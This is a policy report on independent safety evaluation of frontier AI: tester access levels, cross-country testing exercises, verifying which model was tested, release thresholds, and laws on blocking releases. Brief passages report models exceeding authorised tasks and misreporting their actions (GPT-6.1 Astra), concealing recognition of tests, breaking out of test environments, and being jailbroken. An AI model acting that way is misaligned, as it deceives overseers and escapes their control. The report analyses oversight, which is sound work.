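A model's internal activity can reveal things that its written answers do not. Anthropic needed access to that activity to measure how often Mythos Preview recognised a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and an outside tester limited to queries could not have measured this. According to Charnock and colleagues, as of January 2026 outside evaluators had used white-box methods on open models but not on closed ones. Goodfire's work at OpenAI may be one of the first exceptions.

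More of one kind of access does not fully make up for too little of another. A complete description of the training data will not expose a backdoor that testers can find only by inspecting the model's internals. A tester who receives thousands of pages of internal records but has only three days to read them gains very little.

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels:

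- Access Level 1 provides queries with the safeguards on or off, the model's reasoning, basic facts about its training and at least 20 working days. They consider it suitable for minor updates and low-risk models.
- Access Level 2 adds further training, probabilities and a detailed account of the developer's own tests, for models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors.
- Access Level 3 adds the model's internals, full internal reports and more than 20 working days, for cases in which a decision to release depends on the result.

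The paper presents Level 1 as the minimum under the European code, though it acknowledges that the code is open to interpretation. In one place it describes Level 1's 20 days as too short for designing new tests, and in another as long enough. Even so, the scheme would improve on the current practice of describing any access as "independent testing". Under it, three days with GPT-6 Astra falls below the lowest level.

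### How far a reader can trust the conclusion

Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale, with four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The level depends on how much the auditor has to take on trust.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The paper describes this level as the best of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of risks across the whole company. The paper proposes it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 go further, and at AAL-4 the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. For technical and organisational reasons, nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

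METR's earlier work with OpenAI illustrates the difference. OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could report this statement but not check it, so readers had to trust OpenAI. If METR had seen the internal results, it could have made the comparison itself. METR's current access at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 because it covers company practices and incidents, although Anthropic still decides what counts as privileged.

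Under an agreement between rival states, a government that suspects a foreign company of hiding results, perhaps with help from the company's home state, would want AAL-4. That level isn't achievable yet, so for now the government would have to accept a lower level of assurance or pay for research into better methods.

### Secrets and security

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert list seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities by a competitor, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after the work has ended. Charnock and colleagues add that a tester can estimate a model's size and structure from the probabilities it returns. People who evaluate several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A dishonest tester could use a version without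 safeguards to plan a cyberattack.

Most of the remedies come from other industries:

- The model stays on the developer's servers, and testers reach its internals through a controlled interface or at the company's offices.
- Accounts expire automatically and open only what each person needs.
- Logs record which files each tester opened and what they did.
- Vetted staff read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room, under a non-disclosure agreement.
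- The developer appoints one person to coordinate the work, which reduces the demands on everyone else.

These measures are familiar to banks, drug companies and their inspectors, and Charnock and colleagues conclude that they would probably make Access Level 2 safe enough today. That conclusion rests on judgement rather than measurement, as do the risk ratings from Hurel and colleagues, who gathered the opinions of 39 experts in a project that Google supported. The listed measures protect better against theft than against the spread of know-how, which testers keep after their accounts expire. Waiting periods before testers can join a competitor would help with that.

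Newer techniques could reduce the need for trust. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that could run an evaluator's test on a developer's model without showing either side the other's secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a company prove a statement about its model or data without revealing anything else. Both are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use on the largest models. Existing enclave systems, for instance, need all parties online at the same time.

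Trade secrets cause a harder dispute because the same fact, such as the amount of computing power used in training, can be both commercially valuable and essential to judging a risk. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A short delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use, but it should have a fixed end.

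Anthropic's terms with METR suggest a workable compromise. The evaluator sees confidential material, the company may remove it from the public version, and the evaluator may explain how the removal affects its conclusion. This works only for material the evaluator has seen. METR has no access to model architecture, so it cannot tell readers whether anything there would have changed its assessment.

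## Reporting results and comparing them across borders

Most governments will never have direct access to a frontier AI company, so they have to rely on another country's report. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 without releasing it to the public, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI published its findings six days later. Other governments could read them but not repeat the tests. How much they should trust such a report depends partly on whether a second institute would have reached the same result.

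Britain and the United States began testing models together in 2024. They signed an agreement in April and had carried out several joint exercises by November, according to AISI. That year they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Joint tests combine two teams' skills, but they do not show whether the teams would have reached the same conclusions separately.

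### A network that dropped "safety" from its name

Governments agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to create an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) expected some members to resist including the Chinese government and suggested admitting Chinese researchers or university centres as associates or observers instead.

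In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already removed "safety" from their names that year, as CyberScoop noted. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says the Network now focuses on strengthening the science behind AI evaluation. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) is more political, saying that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". That aim makes Chinese membership unlikely for now. One advantage of the narrower purpose is that members can agree on how to measure an ability without agreeing on how much of it is dangerous.

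In February 2026 the Network published eight areas of agreement. Evaluators should:

- state the purpose of a test before they develop it;
- make their methods transparent and, in principle, repeatable;
- match their elicitation effort to the purpose;
- check quality, for example by reading transcripts;
- describe each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- report uncertainty and design tests with real use in mind;
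- consider different languages and cultures.

The members did not settle whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, what to prioritise when money and time are short, what to share, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test whole systems rather than models.

Two institutes could follow all eight principles and still publish very different scores. One might work hard on its prompts to measure the best a model can do, while the other uses plain instructions to measure how the model performs in expected use.

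### One model in three countries

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' pilot exercise in October and November 2024 shows how large such differences can be. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports their results on two public benchmarks, one of school mathematics and one of reading comprehension.

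| Institute | Mathematics, first result | Mathematics, after joint checking | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 |

In the mathematics test, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, yet their first scores differed by 6.5 points. The teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to different token limits and to differences in how each team's software extracted the final answer from the model's text. Singapore's corrected score nearly matched the American one. A reader with only short summaries of the method would have had little chance of finding the cause.

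In the reading test, Britain and Singapore gave the model basic instructions, while the United States had it reason step by step and spent more time improving the prompt. None of the three made a mistake, but if an agreement had required governments to act when a model reached 80 on this test, only the American result would have triggered action.

The institutes discussed registering experiments in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results. They found that publishing a range of scores from different prompting strategies was more informative than publishing a single score.

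### Ten languages, then agents

The two later exercises moved from school mathematics to harmful requests, fraud and hacking. Nine members took part in each. The United States was not among them, although the hacking tests used software that CAISI had written. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counted only three published exercises by November 2026.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Who ran the models |
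|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading, knowledge in 14 languages | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| Multilingual, 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each |
| Agents, 2025: fraud and data leaks | Two, unnamed | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations |
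| Agents, 2025: hacking | Two open models, unnamed | 119 exercises | Britain, Australia, the EU's AI Office |

#### Translation and graders

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the multilingual exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking, according to the full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). A language model graded the answers, and people who knew each language then regraded them. The human graders judged 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's.

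The automated grader disagreed with people on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information, which the grader marked as safe because of the warning. All languages scored within about 10 to 15 per cent of English. Because the disagreement rate for Japanese was larger than that gap, a comparison of English and Japanese based on the automated grades alone could have missed a real difference or shown a false one.

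Test results can legitimately differ between countries. Canada's institute translated its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and culture that Hong Kong immigrants face in Canada. Some misuse prompts became invalid because what they asked for was no longer misuse in that setting. Two governments should not expect identical results on a harm that their laws define differently. Legal differences matter less for a working cyberattack or a pathogen, which are dangerous regardless of local law.

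Testing agents added another source of error. For *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had to translate both the tasks and the simulated tools, such as a program for sending messages. If a translator changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail and the agent would look less able than it was. On average, the two models tested behaved safely in about 46 and 23 per cent of tasks. Automated graders disagreed with human graders in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the grader and the language, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Human graders usually failed an agent that began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, but some automated graders passed it because it had not finished the task.

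#### Settings and shared mistakes

In the hacking exercises, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office changed one setting at a time. Rewording the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect. Making the output more random lowered one model's score but not the other's. The choice of benchmark mattered most. The stronger model solved about 68 per cent of the tasks in one benchmark and 11 per cent in the other, so a country that reported only "the model's hacking score" would tell its partners very little.

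Both models stopped improving before they had used 1 million tokens per attempt. AISI's later tests of newer models still found gains at 50 million. If the Network had fixed a limit of 1 million in 2025 to make results comparable, every member that followed it would soon have been underestimating new models.

Countries that use the same test also share any mistakes in it. In one exercise, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file the models had to open, which directly caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. In another, the test environment could not download a necessary file, and both models failed all ten times. Any institute using the same set-up would probably have got the same misleading result. Agreement between two countries is therefore evidence against an error by one team, but not against a fault in the test they share.

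Most members did not produce independent results. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, but there is no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any exercise. They may have chosen this division of labour, but a state that writes the questions and never runs the model has to trust whoever does. Adan and colleagues want each participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work.

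In these exercises, institutes that test the same downloadable model and compare their code can get scores within two points of each other, while institutes that use their own methods can differ by nine points on a simple reading test. None of the exercises shows how closely institutes would agree about a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, which is what governments most need to know.

### What a second state needs to see

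In July 2026 the Network completed its guidance on automated tests, and several members published advice on its open questions (UK AI Security Institute, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (on the website of ISED, Canada's industry department) covers reporting. It recommends as much transparency as possible by default. At a minimum, evaluators should explain the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest.

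ISED asks evaluators to report a confidence interval with almost every score. It also asks them to disclose the instructions they gave to an automated grader and how much people checked its grades. Both details would have mattered a great deal in the Japanese and Telugu tests.

The three institutes in the pilot explained their different mathematics scores only after exchanging code and transcripts, which suggests that reports should also include both. The table combines this lesson with the Canadian advice, which distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies (such as other governments' institutes) and the developer.

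| Part of the report | What another state can do with it | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and the use it covers | Decide whether the result answers its own question | Public |
| Model version, settings, tools and filters | Check whether its citizens use the same system | Public |
| Scoring method and human checks | Judge whether the score measures the claimed ability | Public, unless it reveals an attack |
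| Uncertainty, known faults and time allowed | Decide how much weight the result can bear | Public |
| Payments and other ties to the developer | Look for bias | Public |
| Code and transcripts | Find out why its own result differs | Public if harmless, otherwise trusted institutes |
| Working jailbreaks | Check that the developer has repaired them | Developer and trusted institutes |
| Hazardous questions and private test items | Repeat the test | Vetted recipients who need them |

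Evaluators withhold dangerous details and private test items for different reasons. A set of questions about nerve agents or cyberattacks may include correct answers that would directly help an attacker, and a detailed account of a jailbreak shows how to use it. Private test items may be harmless, but they have to stay out of training data. ISED warns that releasing even part of a set is risky because developers can generate similar questions from it, so evaluators need to hold back a large proportion.

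Evaluators who withhold the questions can still explain how they wrote and checked them, and perhaps publish invented examples. Outsiders can then judge the test's design but can't repeat the test, so other states have the most difficulty checking the results they have most reason to check.

Allies can partly solve this by sharing sensitive material privately. Under a plan published in October (The St Kitts Nevis Observer, 2026), Britain and Canada will exchange more information on AI security, with sensitive reports going through Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with Australia, New Zealand and the United States. The two governments will also explore coordinated evaluations. Six of the Network's ten members are outside Five Eyes, so they would receive only the public version. But Adan, Guest and Araujo pointed out that companies may be less willing to sign voluntary testing agreements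 if they expect the results to be shared widely.

### A public repository with gaps

The Paris Call foresees a public repository of non-sensitive results in standard formats, but this is still only a plan. The repository could save governments from repeating simple tests, and it would make it easier to notice when two institutes got different scores for the same model. Agreeing on a standard format may take time because the Network has not settled how flexible a report template should be.

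Including only "non-sensitive" results creates a larger problem. If evaluators leave out every worrying result in biology or hacking, the repository will make models look safer than they are. A reader who finds no biology result for a model will not know whether nobody tested it or the result was too alarming to publish. The organisers could avoid this by listing every test with the model version, date, tester and subject, and marking the result as withheld where necessary. Such an entry would help an attacker very little, although it might embarrass a developer.

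The repository would also need to keep old entries and link them to later corrections. Otherwise people could keep citing Singapore's 89.9 per cent long after the institute had found the cause and replaced the figure.

### How China tests models

China has binding rules on testing, but they apply mainly to services for the public. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, explains them in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, published in The Indian Express. Under the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, a company may have to complete a security assessment and file it with the authorities before launching such a service in mainland China. Regulators can inspect the training data, its labelling and the algorithms. After launch, the company must control content, protect users and label AI-generated material. A model used only inside a company seems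 to fall outside these rules, even though the most serious incidents of 2026 began with internal use or testing.

A separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 from TC260, a national standards committee, covers the dangers that concern Western testing institutes. These include models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. The framework also recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is guidance and gives outside evaluators no right of access.

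The binding rules may be moving in the same direction. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the Cyberspace Administration of China recently began to require safety tests, behavioural controls and protection against loss of control. Officials have also visited Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. Lee and Hedlin still think the authorities will have to require testing before those models are released, which suggests that current practice does not go that far.

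The Star counts China among the countries with an institute like Britain's. Lee and Hedlin disagree, because no specialised central body there has a clear mandate. Several ministries and agencies share oversight, and some lack technical staff. Many of the best specialists work at research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's model or records. Both accounts can be accurate, since China has institutes that study AI safety but has not given them the authority to test. In an exchange with the United States, the Chinese officials with the power to obtain results may therefore not be the people who can interpret them.

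No federal law in the United States specifically requires companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, so the government may not have the information it would be expected to pass on.

### What rivals could exchange

A test result may show a rival how far ahead a company is, and a good elicitation method can make the rival's own model more useful. Transcripts are also sensitive because they can be used for distillation, which means training one model on another's output. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that in September 2026, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of systematically distilling American models. China called the accusation groundless. American officials would be reluctant to hand over thousands of transcripts from a frontier model, even if every answer was harmless.

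Other information carries less risk. Adan, Guest and Araujo include evaluation standards, software for running tests and definitions of an incident in this category. After the escapes of 2026, both countries would also benefit from exchanging rules for containing a dangerous test. They could go further by repeating the Network's pilot. Each side would test the same downloadable model on the same mathematics questions, then compare code and scores. Both would find out whether their testers could reproduce a result, without learning much about the other's best systems.

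The two governments have concentrated on incidents instead. Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested alerts when an AI agent breaks into computers in the other country or causes serious physical or economic damage. Such an alert can describe what happened without giving the model's test scores. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

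Some people in China support going beyond alerts. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) calls for evaluations that produce comparable evidence and for joint ways of checking whether developers keep their safety commitments. The World Internet Conference published the report, and its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, but it does not represent any government's position. Its survey of 24 countries found most weaker on evaluation and verification than on setting up institutions.

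### Was it the stated model?

If China received an American report that a model had failed every test of bioweapons knowledge, it would want to know that the Americans had tested the same model their companies were using, because a weaker model would produce the same reassuring result.

Any government can easily check the reported results for a downloadable model by getting the file and running its own tests. AISI has done this with two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. Most leading American models are closed, so China cannot test them this way, and special verification methods are needed more for American models than for Chinese ones.

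One possible method is a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single number in the model changes the code, but nobody can reconstruct the model from it. A developer could give both governments the fingerprint before a test, and inspectors would later recalculate it from the model running in the company's data centre. A match would show that this model was the one the developer had fingerprinted, but not that it was the one tested.

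To check that the recorded answers came from the stated model, inspectors could choose some at random and watch the model produce them again with the same settings. If 5 per cent of the answers had come from a different model, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>) of including at least one of them. The inspectors would have to tolerate small differences, since hardware and hosting can affect a model's output even when nobody is cheating.

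| Check | What it could confirm | What stays uncertain | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a downloaded copy | The result for that file | Modified versions in products | In use for open models |
| Fingerprint of the model file | The model in use is the file that the developer registered | Whether the test used it; filters and tools | Common for other software; in no announced US–China arrangement |
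| Repeat a random sample of answers | The answers came from that file | Whether testers tried hard enough | In no announced US–China arrangement |
| Run the test in a secure enclave | The stated test ran on the stated file | Whether both sides trust the chip | Too cumbersome for routine use on the largest models |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The same, without revealing the model | Whether the test was a good one | Too slow for routine use on the largest models |

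Secure enclaves are politically difficult because each side has to trust the hardware. Chinese inspectors might suspect that an American-designed chip signs false statements, and American inspectors would worry about the same thing with a Chinese one.

Even if the model's identity could be checked perfectly, a government that wanted a low score could cheat by giving the model plain instructions and a small token limit. In the 2024 pilot, three friendly institutes got scores up to nine points apart on the reading test just because they prompted the same model differently. Rival governments would therefore have to agree on the prompts, tools and computing budget before the test, and let each other's specialists try to get a higher score.

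## Deciding what follows from a result

Two governments could agree on a test's prompts, budget and score and still disagree about what the developer has to do next. If they don't specify a consequence, a company could find that its model breaks into networks, publish the finding and release the model anyway without breaking any commitment. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, separates a "detection layer" of audits and disclosure from a "consequence layer", and points out that detection binds nobody if no consequence follows.

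There are three main ways to decide what follows from a test result. A pass mark is a score that the model must meet before release. A threshold is a level of capability at which the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going ahead. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and a reviewer accepts or rejects it as a whole.

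### One result under three rules

Suppose a model with its safeguards off attacks a simulated company network 20 times and takes it over 6 times. The observed success rate is 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 12 to 54 per cent.

A government with a pass mark of 25 per cent would block this model. The rule is simple and anyone can check how the government applied it, but the outcome depends heavily on luck. A model with a true rate of 30 per cent has about a 42 per cent chance of passing by succeeding five times or fewer. If the developer may repeat the test once and keep the better result, the chance rises to 66 per cent.

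*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommends building a margin of safety into thresholds. Here the government could demand 95 per cent confidence that the true success rate is below 25 per cent, which allows at most one success in 20 attempts. The 30 per cent model would then almost never pass, but a model with a true rate of 10 per cent would fail about 61 per cent of the time. More attempts would reduce both kinds of error, but a pass mark would still ignore who will use the model and which safeguards they would have to get past.

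A second government sets a threshold at 10 per cent and requires any developer whose model reaches it to show that skilled attackers need more than 1,000 hours on average to break the safeguards. The whole interval lies above 10 per cent, so the decision now depends mainly on the safeguards. An outside team has attacked them for 900 hours without causing a serious failure. By the earlier rule of dividing by three, that supports an average of only about 300 hours, so the developer has to wait until it has stronger evidence. Stelling and colleagues describe this kind of rule as an "if-then" pair, and want companies to commit to pausing if they can't meet the "then" requirement.

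A third government asks for a safety case. Stelling and colleagues list three usual arguments: the model lacks the dangerous ability, the safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or the model is unlikely to attempt harm. The six takeovers rule out the first argument. The developer therefore proposes to supply the model to only 40 vetted security firms, restrict it to networks those firms have registered, and keep logs. The reviewer asks what would happen if an employee sold a login. The developer adds physical security keys, and the reviewer approves the plan for six months but refuses a public release.

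The same six successes have led to a ban, a delay and a limited release. The safety case included the most evidence, but it depends most on the reviewer, and the developer chose what to put in it. A pass mark makes the most sense for a model that anyone will be able to download, because users could remove the safeguards that the other two decisions depend on.

### How companies use thresholds

Most developers' policies use the second method. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 of them. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development.

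Few of the thresholds are numbers. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful" help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. In the Cambridge laboratory trial, models made novices an estimated 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task, but the interval included the possibility of no benefit, so the result could support either side of an argument about whether the help was "meaningful". Meta's threshold is whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival has already released a model that can do the same, Meta's model may no longer be unique, so this threshold can rise as competitors' models improve, whereas OpenAI's 2021 baseline is fixed.

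A model at High, the lower of OpenAI's two levels, needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment. A model at Critical also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it.

At the start of September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown vulnerabilities and work out how to attack secure systems without human guidance, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI began releasing it within days, but with restrictions. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full abilities. Releasing the model this way is consistent with OpenAI's policy, but OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

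The decision was different for the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but shelved it on 28 September, after internal tests found that the model went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI will keep the base model and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

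This is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release even when a delay hurts the company commercially. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched a competing model. But the policy that METR compared tracks only biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI therefore released the model that had crossed its highest threshold and held back another for faults those thresholds did not cover. Jain's "bar" may be strict, but outsiders cannot tell, and they would not know if OpenAI lowered it for a later version.

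Companies can also change what they have promised to do after a result. Until early 2026, Anthropic's policy set required safeguards for each capability threshold and committed the company to pause if they were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February dropped the unconditional commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a reasonable argument for this, since a company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But outsiders now cannot tell whether the commitment applies without knowing how far ahead Anthropic is, and Anthropic makes that judgement.

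#### Scores for the policies

In 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy, Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 policies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. For example, a policy should specify the largest risk the company will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm, and who verifies the company's decisions.

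Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18. No company reached 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Most companies could triple their scores by copying the best existing answer to every criterion, which would bring them to 54 per cent. The largest gap between typical and best practice was in governance, where the median was 20 per cent and the combined best answers reached 75.

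The scores involve subjective judgement and cover only written policies, not behaviour. But someone deciding whether a promise has been kept needs to rely on the written policy, and phrases such as "may consider" leave little to check. Newman and colleagues object to companies setting their own thresholds, since food and drug makers are not the only judges of their products' safety. They want governments, academics and civil society groups to help set the thresholds as well as check them.

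### What the law requires

Of the main laws on frontier models, only the European Union's AI Act explicitly requires testing. A developer whose general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and document the work. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

The Code of Practice adds detail to the Act, and companies can choose to sign it as a way to show that they comply. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Appendix 3 requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result reflects the model rather than a fault in the test), external validity and reproducibility. The differing scores in the Network's 2024 pilot suggest that reproducibility could be hard to achieve. The Code also calls for qualified outside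 evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company looked for evaluators and could not find any.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but a developer does not need the Commission's approval before release.

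American states have required less. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that match existing industry practice became law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds and assesses whether a model has reached them. The penalty for a violation can be up to $1 million, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

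SB 53 makes the promises in a company's own safety framework legally binding. If a company promises to run a particular test before every release, it breaks the law by skipping that test. A promise only to "consider" testing is much harder to break, so companies have a reason to write vaguely. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that both states already require safety frameworks and reports on new models, and that regular independent evaluation would go beyond their laws.

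Illinois's SB 315 seems to go further than the California and New York measures by requiring a yearly audit by an independent third party. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the proposal that Khan examines, builds on all three state measures and includes such an audit. The idea probably comes from Illinois, since the other two states do not require one. Like the audits in the White House Accord, the proposed audit would examine a company's controls rather than test its model.

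| Law | A test | An outside check | A plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Required | Outside evaluators for signatories, with exceptions | Signatories give it to the EU's AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Only if the company's plan promises one | Not required | Published, and binding on the company |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Not required | Published |
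| Illinois, SB 315 | Probably as in California | Probably a yearly audit | Published |

A court could also require outside safety verification before deployment. Asianet Newsable reports that Florida's attorney general has asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without it.

### Who may stop a release

The American government has already stopped a model without a law written for that purpose. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive that in effect suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's Fable 5. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) explains that another company had found a jailbreak and reported it to officials who had not been involved in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without saying why or what had changed.

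Sexton notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities but the government treated it very differently. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and nobody explained why a jailbreak would be enough to suspend one model but not the other. The government had not stated a test for suspending a model, which makes suspensions hard for developers to plan for, just as tests without consequences are hard for the public to rely on.

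#### The rival proposals

OpenAI has proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it has enough staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan finds that this makes a "mandatory" evaluation closer to an advisory one. Publicity and the threat of a lawsuit may discipline a company in most cases, but damages do not undo a biological attack. OpenAI's design does avoid making one government office the censor of new technology, which Khan considers a legitimate aim.

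Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a power to block. He compared it with aviation, where an aircraft must pass technical inspections before it flies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The framework from Anthropic (2026) is more cautious than that comparison suggests. It offers several options, in one of which an agency could act on four grounds:

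- the developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation;
- the evaluator was not qualified or independent enough;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards on.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the fault or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Two suggested safeguards would prevent the agency from acting on its own view of the risk and require it to go to court. The third ground is particularly useful because it would make inadequate access, such as Apollo's three days with Astra, a possible reason to delay a release.

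By the autumn, Anthropic had given members of Congress a draft bill with a much narrower power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if the model could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in the near future. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a block, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The department would find it hard to prove a near-term danger from a capability score, because six takeovers of a simulated network do not show that anyone is about to attack a hospital.

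Members of Congress have proposals of their own:

- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, relies on licensed private auditors, who must report an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend a model, even during development. Sexton objects that nobody has to decide before release whether to block it.
- Another July bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
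- A Senate draft would allow the government to block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports.
- The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that deployment would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

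| Proposal | Who evaluates | Who can stop a release | If the review is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Nobody | The developer may release |
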